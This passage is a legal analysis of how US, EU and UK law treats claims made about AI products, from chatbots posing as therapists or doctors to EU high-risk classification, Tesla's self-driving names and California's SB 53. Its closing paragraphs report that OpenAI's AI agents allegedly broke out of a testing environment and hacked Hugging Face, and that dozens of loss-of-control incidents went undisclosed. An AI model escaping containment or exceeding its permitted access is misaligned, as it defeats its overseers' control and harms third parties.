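| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Representing that AI can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist; offering AI specifically programmed to provide such care | The state's public and behavioural health division | Up to $15,000 per violation |

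California's law covers titles in a system's "advertising or functionality," so a chatbot that uses "M.D." in conversation can put its developer in breach even if the website never uses the term. The law applies to companies that develop or deploy the system. If a lab's customer builds a fake doctor on its model, the lab could argue that only the customer developed that character. Whether that argument succeeds might depend on how much control the lab kept.

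Illinois regulates the use of AI in therapy as well as how companies describe their products. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. The law exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy, so how a company describes its product still affects whether the law applies.

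Nevada's law covers claims of ability as well as false titles. A company that advertised an AI counsellor could still break the law even if it openly described the counsellor as software and had a good trial to support its claims. That evidence would be a defence under Section 5, but not in Nevada, where the claim is unlawful because the counsellor is AI.

If a regulator counted each conversation as a violation, a hundred conversations could lead to fines of up to $1 million in Illinois or $1.5 million in Nevada.

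By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). California is not among them because AB 489 restricts how an AI system presents itself but does not ban AI therapy.

### What about an assistant that never claims a licence?

Suppose someone tells a general assistant what the investigator told Emilie. The assistant could claim to be a psychiatrist, which would be claiming a false credential. It could discuss the symptoms with the confidence and vocabulary of one, which might imply competence. Or it could identify itself as AI, say it may be wrong, and still advise the person to stop taking a medicine. These cases raise different legal problems, and the states' theories apply best to the first.

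A false credential is easy to prove, because an official can look up the licence number. A lab can also prevent one fairly easily by training its model to drop a role and identify itself as AI whenever someone sincerely asks whether it is a doctor. The lab may need to test this in long role-plays and on products that other companies build with the model. But if the training works, it addresses most of Pennsylvania's theory without changing the model's medical advice.

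Implied competence is harder to judge than an explicit claim to be a doctor. California's ban on implying a licensed human does not fit an assistant that clearly introduces itself as AI, however expert it sounds. State consumer protection law is more suitable, because its test is what reasonable users would believe. If a lab's advertisements show the assistant interpreting symptoms and the assistant then sounds certain in conversation, a state could argue that the advertisements and the tone together imply reliability that the lab must be able to prove. A confident tone alone would be a weak basis for a case, since the same model also sounds confident on nonmedical subjects such as cooking.

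A chatbot's medical advice can do harm even if the chatbot never claims to be a doctor. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he says he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Honestly describing ChatGPT as software would not resolve this dispute, which is about what ChatGPT advised and what happened as a result.

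A state could try to treat such advice as the unlicensed practice of medicine. Pennsylvania's Act prohibits practising medicine as well as pretending to, and it defines medicine broadly, by the aims of curing disease and preserving health. Nearly every health book is written with those aims, so the state would need to distinguish general information from advice about one person's condition, and a chatbot gives both. The state would also face a stronger First Amendment defence than in Emilie's case, because it would restrict advice that might be accurate and honestly presented. *Chiles v. Salazar*, the talk therapy case, would support that defence.

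*Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), by the law firm Troutman, warns that the suit could have sweeping implications for health technology companies. How far they reach depends on which part of the Act a court applies. If it relies on Emilie's claim to a title and licence number, a general assistant that claims neither would be largely unaffected. If it finds that Emilie practised medicine by discussing depression and offering an assessment, the ruling would cover much of what general assistants already do. A disclaimer would not be enough to comply, so a lab would have to make its model refuse individual medical questions in Pennsylvania.

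## Does European law treat a general-purpose product as meant for high-risk uses?

In May 2026 the European Commission proposed draft guidelines for the AI Act under which a company that sells an assistant for every purpose also intends the high-risk ones, unless it consistently rules them out. The US approach to medical devices is nearly the opposite. To treat a general assistant as a medical device, a US regulator needs evidence that the seller meant it for medicine, and a sales page that promises help with anything provides very little.

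### How the AI Act decides what a system is for

Most of the Act's high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, promotional or sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. Advertisements are therefore part of the Act's definition, whereas the US rule treats them as one kind of evidence about what the seller wants.

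Article 3(13) separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission describes as a use outside the intended purpose. If a teacher grades exams with a program sold for correcting spelling, that does not make the program high-risk for the seller.

Article 6 bases a system's risk class on its intended purpose. Article 6(1) covers regulated products that need an outside assessment, along with their safety components, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. That annex has eight areas, but the European Commission stresses that only the specific uses named within each area count as high-risk.

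Ordinary medical advice is not among them. The closest entry covers emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and other emergency services, and the triage of emergency patients. It seems aimed at tools for emergency services and hospitals. A chatbot that discusses symptoms with people at home would therefore normally become high-risk through medical device law, if at all.

The provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A promise that a person will check every output doesn't change the system's purpose. Under the Commission's reading, human oversight is one of the duties that apply to a high-risk system and doesn't exempt a system from that classification.

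The provider's wording matters much less for some safety components. A component counts as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak. A company that built a general model into such an appliance couldn't avoid this classification by calling the model a convenience feature.

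### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The general definition does not settle what a provider intends when it describes its product as useful for almost everything. The Commission answers this in paragraph 12 of the draft, which covers general-purpose systems and others with several purposes.

The European Commission would read a provider's materials together, including its sales pages, technical documents, contracts and usage policy. If they present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses throughout the materials, the Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, making the system high-risk. The draft adds that this applies especially where the system's abilities make such uses "feasible and reasonably foreseeable."

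A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by forbidding a high-risk use in one sentence of its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. It has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. The FTC's net impression test is similar.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers explicitly advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch Annex III areas. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* notes that the same concern applies to the assistants that companies build into office software. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) also takes the broad reading and argues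 that the passage upsets some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants.

The phrase "by default" is accurate for a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses. The outcome is less clear for a lab whose usage policy carefully excludes those uses but whose advertisements are merely broad. If nothing in the advertisements contradicts the exclusion, it is more than a bare assertion, but it still doesn't appear in all the materials. A cautious lab would repeat the exclusion on its product pages.

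### A chatbot that forbids hiring decisions and advertises them

Suppose the lab that makes Juniper, the invented assistant from the discussion of US device law, starts selling it to European businesses. The terms of service prohibit customers from using Juniper to make hiring decisions. But the sales page shows Juniper returning a ranked list after a manager uploads 200 CVs and asks, "Who are the five strongest candidates?"

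The lab first has to check whether Annex III covers the use. It does, because the annex includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's website gives CV-sorting software as an example.

Next, the lab has to work out whether it intends that use. Its terms forbid the use but its sales page promotes it, so under paragraph 12 the sales page prevails. A regulator could reach the same result from the Act alone, without relying on the most disputed part of paragraph 12, because Article 3(12) already includes promotional material.

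The lab can't rely on the manager making the final decision, because the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is on the list. Human involvement can matter only under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems whose tasks pose no significant risk. A system may qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a system that does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision.

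Juniper's ranking would probably influence the outcome, because few managers will read the other 195 CVs as closely. The exemption also doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate them. Ranking candidates by their likely performance at work is clearly profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into one file format would have a much better claim to the exemption.

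The current sales page therefore makes Juniper high-risk. The lab would have to manage the risks, run a quality system, and show that Juniper works accurately and that people can oversee it. These duties would be awkward for a general-purpose product, because the lab would need to find out how well Juniper judges candidates for different jobs and in different languages.

The lab could instead remove the CV scene, but that would leave a general promise of help at work alongside a ban in the terms, which is the uncertain case. It would be safer to state on the product page and in the instructions that Juniper is not for selecting or ranking job applicants, and to use other examples, such as drafting a staff newsletter. Training Juniper to refuse to rank applicants would make the exclusion more believable, although paragraph 12, which concerns how the provider describes the product, doesn't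 expressly require a technical block.

A weaker wording might fail. If the lab wrote that customers may use Juniper for hiring "with appropriate human review," the condition might be sensible, but the wording would still permit the listed use instead of excluding it.

### Does the employer become the provider?

The competing reading of the Act puts more emphasis on the customer. Under Article 25(1)(c), a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

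Suppose the lab has excluded hiring everywhere, but a furniture company uses Juniper to rank applicants anyway. The company has then changed Juniper's intended purpose and becomes the provider. If the intended purpose already included hiring, the company has not changed it and is only a deployer, with lighter duties. Paragraph 12 therefore largely determines how many cases Article 25 covers.

BSA, the software industry's main trade group, would rather rely more on Article 25. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that whenever a downstream company uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, that company has modified the intended purpose and must be responsible. It points out that providers may not be able to see or control what their customers do, and it asks the Commission for examples of contract terms that would be enough to exclude high-risk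 uses.

Article 25 gives this argument some support. Legislators would have had little reason to mention general-purpose systems that are not high-risk if every such system were high-risk from the start. But the wording doesn't show that a provider can advertise a hiring tool and leave the duties to its customers. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, state that a general-purpose system may be used as a high-risk system by itself.

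BSA's version would be hard on small customers. The furniture company would owe duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Article 25(2) generally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But the provider does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion would therefore spare the lab both the high-risk duties and the duty to hand over documentation, and the furniture company might have no practical way to comply except to stop using the model for that purpose.

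That may be the right result when the lab really discourages the use, but it would be much less fair to a customer who copied what the sales page showed. The most sensible division would make the lab responsible for uses it promotes and the customer responsible for uses the lab has plainly ruled out. Paragraph 12 mostly does this, but responsibility is harder to assign for the many uses that a lab neither promotes nor rules out. The Commission would assign it to the lab, which can at least end the uncertainty by writing a clear exclusion.

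### Is it still a test of purpose?

BSA made a sharper criticism in September. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. A general-purpose system can serve many ends, and BSA says no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses.

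BSA overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 calls for providers to limit or exclude uses in their materials, which they can do without making those uses impossible. The sentence about foreseeability comes after the requirement that the provider has presented the system broadly and failed to exclude such uses, so a foreseeable use alone would not be enough to treat the system as meant for high-risk uses.

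BSA has a stronger argument based on the Act's definitions. Article 3(12) refers to a *specific* context of use that the provider has *specified*, and "ask it anything" doesn't specify one. If a use the provider never specified can count as intended partly because it was foreseeable, intended purpose becomes hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse. The Commission could answer that a company that invites every use has included hiring, and that it would be odd to reward vagueness. Both readings are reasonable, and only the EU's Court of Justice can choose between them.

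BSA also objects to how the draft handles systems made of several parts. The European Commission would treat parts, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. A part that would be exempt alone could then lose its exemption. The Commission wants to stop providers from splitting a high-risk tool into parts that look harmless. BSA worries that a company could take on high-risk duties because someone else built its low-risk component into a hiring tool. That worry is fair if the company didn't know about the combination, and the final guidelines could address it by stating who is responsible for the combined system.

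Some civil society groups have the opposite complaint. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) argues that the requirement of intent makes it very difficult to class almost any AI application that affects elections as high-risk, and that even tools for aiming political advertisements at small groups of voters hardly fit the Act's narrow definitions. Paragraph 12 wouldn't solve this, because it can only bring in uses that Annex III already lists. A provider of a specialised tool can also describe a narrow purpose just outside the list, which is harder for the seller of a general assistant to do.

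### The guidelines are still a draft

The Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July, a month later than it had first planned. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups were concerned the guidelines would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

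The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December, so it is still unknown whether paragraph 12 will remain. It was working on related documents in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had published a draft template for assessing how some high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights, with comments open until January 2027.

The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to start from them. Secure Privacy advises providers that disagree with the Commission's reading to keep a written record of their reasons.

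Providers have some time to prepare because the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The Council gave the amendments its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

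Under the draft guidelines, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 are also exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. BSA wants the cut-off moved to December 2027 to match the new timetable. Either date would probably protect a leading chatbot only briefly, because labs often replace the underlying models. The exemption is more useful to the seller of a CV-sorting program that hardly changes.

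### Medical device law starts from the opposite assumption

Like the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional or sales materials. Its definition also includes what the manufacturer specifies in the clinical evaluation, the formal review of evidence that the device works safely in patients.

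According to Recital 19 of the Medical Device Regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. A word processor, for example, does not become a device when a hospital uses it to write patient notes. Recitals guide interpretation and are not themselves rules, but this one gives a lab a strong argument that a broadly marketed chatbot falls outside device law.

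The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Brain Products* (2012), under the directive that preceded the Regulation. A company sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, and a competitor argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. The seller said it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose.

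The Court did apply device law to software in *Snitem* (2017). The program compared a patient's data with a doctor's proposed prescription to find dangerous interactions and excessive doses, and it was a medical device even though it did not act on the body. A lab that advertised its chatbot for checking whether a person's medicines are safe together would be offering much the same function, and would have difficulty calling the chatbot general software.

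Paragraph 12 doesn't seem to change this, though someone might argue that a broadly marketed chatbot must also be intended for diagnosis, because the paragraph is among the principles that apply to both routes to high-risk status. The European Commission states elsewhere in the draft that Article 6(1) does not extend product laws to products they don't already cover, so a chatbot would first have to be a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation's own test.

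The same sales page could therefore have opposite effects under different EU laws. If a lab writes only "Juniper can help with anything," Juniper would count as intended for ranking job applicants under paragraph 12. Under device law, it would probably still count as general software, even when someone asks it about a lump. This is strange for a rule meant to follow risk, because a wrong answer about a lump can do more harm than an unfair shortlist. The difference arises because Annex III lists employment directly and leaves most of medicine to an older law.

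The position changes if the lab makes a medical claim, such as "Describe your symptoms and Juniper will tell you what is wrong." That claim gives Juniper a diagnostic purpose. Under the Regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and to a higher class if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body must assess devices in class IIa and above, and that requirement also brings the software under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The claim would therefore add duties under both the Regulation and the AI Act.

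Even after certification, the lab would face limits on its advertising. Article 7 of the Regulation bans misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance, and bans sellers from suggesting uses that the outside body didn't assess. If that body had assessed Juniper only for skin rashes, the lab could not advertise it for chest pain.

A disclaimer is most useful here when the rest of the marketing is consistent with it. If a lab sells a health feature while saying it is not meant for diagnosis, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health in the US, a European authority would have to compare that statement with the examples and promises in the product's marketing.

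### How broad can a medical purpose be in Britain?

British medical device law also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The MHRA applied this test to language models in a 2023 blog post. A model is likely to be a device if its developer adapts or directs it specifically to medical purposes, or claims that people can use it for such a purpose. A model directed only toward general purposes, with no medical claims, is unlikely to be one.

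A company that does want its language model certified may struggle to define its intended use and test it. The MHRA has long advised makers of medical software to state who will use it, on which patients and in what setting. A maker of software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays can do this in a sentence and then test the software on suitable X-rays. A company that wants to offer "clinical assistance" with a language model may be unable to list the questions doctors will ask, let alone test the answers to all of them.

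In February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop on this problem, focusing on the scope of intended purpose. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies work through the difficulties of regulating AI medical devices.

Suppose a company wants certification for a model that helps family doctors with 50 conditions. If it needed 300 test cases for each, it would have to prepare 15,000. Adding a second group of patients, such as children, could double the number. The company could reduce the work by starting with ten conditions and adding more as it gathered evidence. But it would then need some way to keep doctors from asking about the other 40, which is hard with a model that will answer nearly any question.

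### Italy and DeepSeek's warnings

European authorities can act on how a company presents a general chatbot without first finding that it has a medical or high-risk purpose. EU consumer law already applies. Under that law, a business misleads its customers if it omits, hides or obscures information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation under that law into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to give users sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible warnings about hallucinations. The authority was concerned that people might rely on false or invented answers because they did not know how the model could fail.

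The authority closed the case by January 2026 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments to make its warnings clearer and easier to find. It did not rule that DeepSeek had broken the law, so the case is limited as a precedent. The case still shows a consumer authority applying ordinary law to how a company presents a general-purpose model. The authority objected to what DeepSeek had failed to make clear, whereas Workado had inflated an accuracy figure and DoNotPay had claimed its product was a professional.

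The remedy, a warning that DeepSeek can invent facts, was also modest. Users who read it know to be careful, but someone who asks about chest pain still can't tell which part of the answer is invented. The warning wouldn't help DeepSeek under paragraph 12 either, because it doesn't exclude any use of the chatbot.

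## What do claim rules do in law, finance, driving and catastrophic risk?

A medical claim can make a chatbot a regulated device before anyone has bought it. In the United States, most other professional uses have no such check before sale. A company can sell software for drafting contracts or checking tax returns without a regulator's approval for that purpose, and the authorities deal with exaggerated claims afterwards.

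### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sells driver-assistance features that can steer and brake while a person supervises them. From May 2021, Tesla called them "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, opened an investigation in 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023.

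California requires a permit for cars that drive themselves on public roads, but not for cars with driver assistance. Calling its driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving" did not mean that Tesla needed the permit, so the name mattered only because it might mislead customers.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the judge calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." The judge also found that "Autopilot" was deliberately ambiguous, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days.

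The California DMV adopted these findings on December 16, 2025 but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension could begin.

After the DMV filed its accusations, Tesla replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it later dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California. The DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that this was enough to avoid the suspension, and added that the cars it had complained about still could not drive autonomously. Tesla did not have to make the cars more capable or stop people from using the features.

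In January 2026 Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. Around the DMV's deadline, it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026) suggests a commercial motive, since the changes pushed owners towards the paid product. Selling a subscription also means Tesla doesn't have to promise that a car will one day drive itself. The ruling did not require these changes, though it may have hastened them.

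The case is good evidence that a naming rule can make a company change a product's name, even one it has defended for years. But the DMV could threaten to stop Tesla's sales in its largest US market for a month, whereas AI labs hold no licence that an American regulator could suspend over exaggerated advertising. The case also took nearly five years from the start of the investigation. An AI lab would replace its model many times in that period, though it might keep the product's name.

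Tesla complied and then sued to overturn the ruling. It argues that nobody could buy either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the feature did not make the car autonomous, as KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported. It also complains that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. No court appears to have decided the suit.

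A lab would probably make similar arguments about its disclaimers. Tesla's arguments are weak for "Full Self-Driving" because the warnings contradict the name instead of narrowing it. They are also hard to reconcile with Tesla's own poll, in which, according to Electrek, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. A third would easily count as the significant minority of consumers that the FTC's test requires.

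People injured in crashes could try to use the finding as evidence against Tesla, which could cost the company more than the name did. In February 2026 a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against the company over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

Customers who want their money back have had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Californian buyers could not sue Tesla as a class over a website statement that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

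Chatbot users would face the same difficulty if they sued over a claim in a launch post that many of them never read. Few people would sue alone over a $20 subscription. The product's name would be a better basis for a class action than the post, since every customer sees it.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American law graduates have to pass before they can practise. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and said this was around the top 10% of test takers, but that ranking depended on which human candidates the model was compared with.

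Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined the claim in a paper published in 2024. He found that the figure of about 90% matched results from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so February candidates tend to score lower. Martínez estimated how the same score would rank against other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
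|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | – |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned the grading of the essays. If the essay score was too high, the percentiles in the table are also too high.

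Under advertising law, OpenAI could have defended "top 10% of test takers" as literally true of the February group. But readers probably thought GPT-4 was being compared with future lawyers, and among people who passed, it was about average. As with Workado's omission, a real result seemed to cover more than the test had. No regulator appears to have challenged OpenAI over the claim.

The claim and the correction are both out of date because GPT-4 is far behind current models, and its bar exam percentile doesn't show how well they handle legal work. Labs now mostly cite tests that are closer to a lawyer's job, along with praise from companies that sell legal software.

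When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, including law. Expert judges compared the model's work with a professional's, which is closer to real work than an exam is. But the 70.9% is an average over all 44 occupations, and a law firm would need the result for lawyers.

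Anthropic's February 2026 launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.6 quoted Harvey, a company that builds legal software on the labs' models. Harvey said the model scored 90.2% on its BigLaw Bench, with perfect scores on 40% of tasks. The benchmark gives partial credit for incomplete work, so 90.2% does not mean that nine in ten answers were fully correct. The FTC holds advertisers responsible for what their endorsements convey, so a lab is responsible for such a claim even when it is quoting a customer.

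These newer claims are more informative about legal work than a bar exam score is, but they don't show how well a tenant facing eviction would do with a chatbot's help. The FTC's order against DoNotPay suggests that if a lab advertised its chatbot as equal to a lawyer, the agency would probably expect evidence that covers clients like that tenant.

### What companies tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has brought its own cases over exaggerated AI claims, a practice often called "AI washing." In March 2024 it settled the first two, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had advertised that it used its clients' data to help its AI predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability.

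Investment advisers must register with a regulator whether or not they use AI, and SEC rules require them to be able to support the factual claims in their advertisements with evidence. A lab whose general chatbot answers a question about pensions is not necessarily an adviser. The SEC can still act against any company that deceives its investors, including one that sells no financial product.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that Nate claimed to complete purchases with AI but relied on contract workers, and that its automation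 rate was essentially zero.

These resemble the FTC's easier cases, and a frontier lab that only slightly overstated its model's abilities would be harder for the FTC to pursue. But smaller exaggerations are also risky when a company offers shares, because private lawsuits can follow. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

A company that sells shares to the public has to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of those shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or, usually, that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that handle the sale can also be liable unless they prove that they took reasonable care.

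The amounts can be much larger than in an advertising case. Suppose a lab sold 100 million shares at $50, and the price later fell by $10. If $4 of that fall came from the discovery that the lab had overstated its model's reliability, buyers who had held their shares throughout could claim up to $400 million.

Opinions and predictions also carry some legal risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a lab wrote that it believed its model was safe for medical questions, but left out an internal test suggesting otherwise, buyers could have a case. Federal law protects many companies' predictions when they come with proper warnings, but not predictions made in initial public offerings.

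Once a lab's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over launch posts and interviews under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. They must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Vague praise is legally safe, as it is in advertising law.

Securities law protects investors rather than patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice. A false statement about a model's medical accuracy matters under Section 11 only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and any compensation goes to shareholders. Patients could still benefit indirectly, because the law gives a lab strong reasons to describe its model's weaknesses frankly in the registration statement, and the FTC could then compare that description with the lab's advertisements.

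### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

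The law defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither definition depends on what a lab says its model is for, so a lab cannot leave the law's scope by rewording its marketing, though it might be able to under device law.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A lab that exaggerated how well its chatbot recognises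 a stroke would not break this rule, even if thousands of people relied on it.

The ban does not cover a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief alone is not enough. Section 5 is stricter, because the FTC can prove deception without showing bad faith. Labs may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what they removed and why.

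Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and depend on its severity. In the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause oddly mentions only large ones.

SB 53 also makes voluntary promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it chooses most of the content, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A developer that promises more therefore has stricter legal duties than one that promises little, though both must address a list of required subjects and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

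SB 53 also requires developers to state a model's intended uses in those release documents. It does not specify how detailed the statement must be, and it attaches no further duties to it. But the FDA could treat the statement as evidence of the developer's intent, which gives developers a reason to leave out medical uses.

A LessWrong forum discussion of the law, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that the ban encourages labs to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. But a large lab must discuss catastrophic risk in its framework and risk summaries, and the good-faith exception should protect an executive who gives an honest and reasonable estimate.

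### Has a lab broken SB 53?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated this coding model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

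OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and had no definitive way to measure that ability. The ambiguity might help OpenAI defend a statement as reasonable, but it helps less with the separate duty to comply with the framework, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

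By September the Midas Project had counted at least three alleged breaches. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework that committed it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which does not cover loss of control.

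This allegation is easier to check than the first, since anyone can look for the tiers in the published reports. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. That reply is also a statement about compliance, so it could be a further violation if it were materially false and not reasonable. Three violations would cost at most $3 million.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's AI agents broke out of a testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies.

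The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

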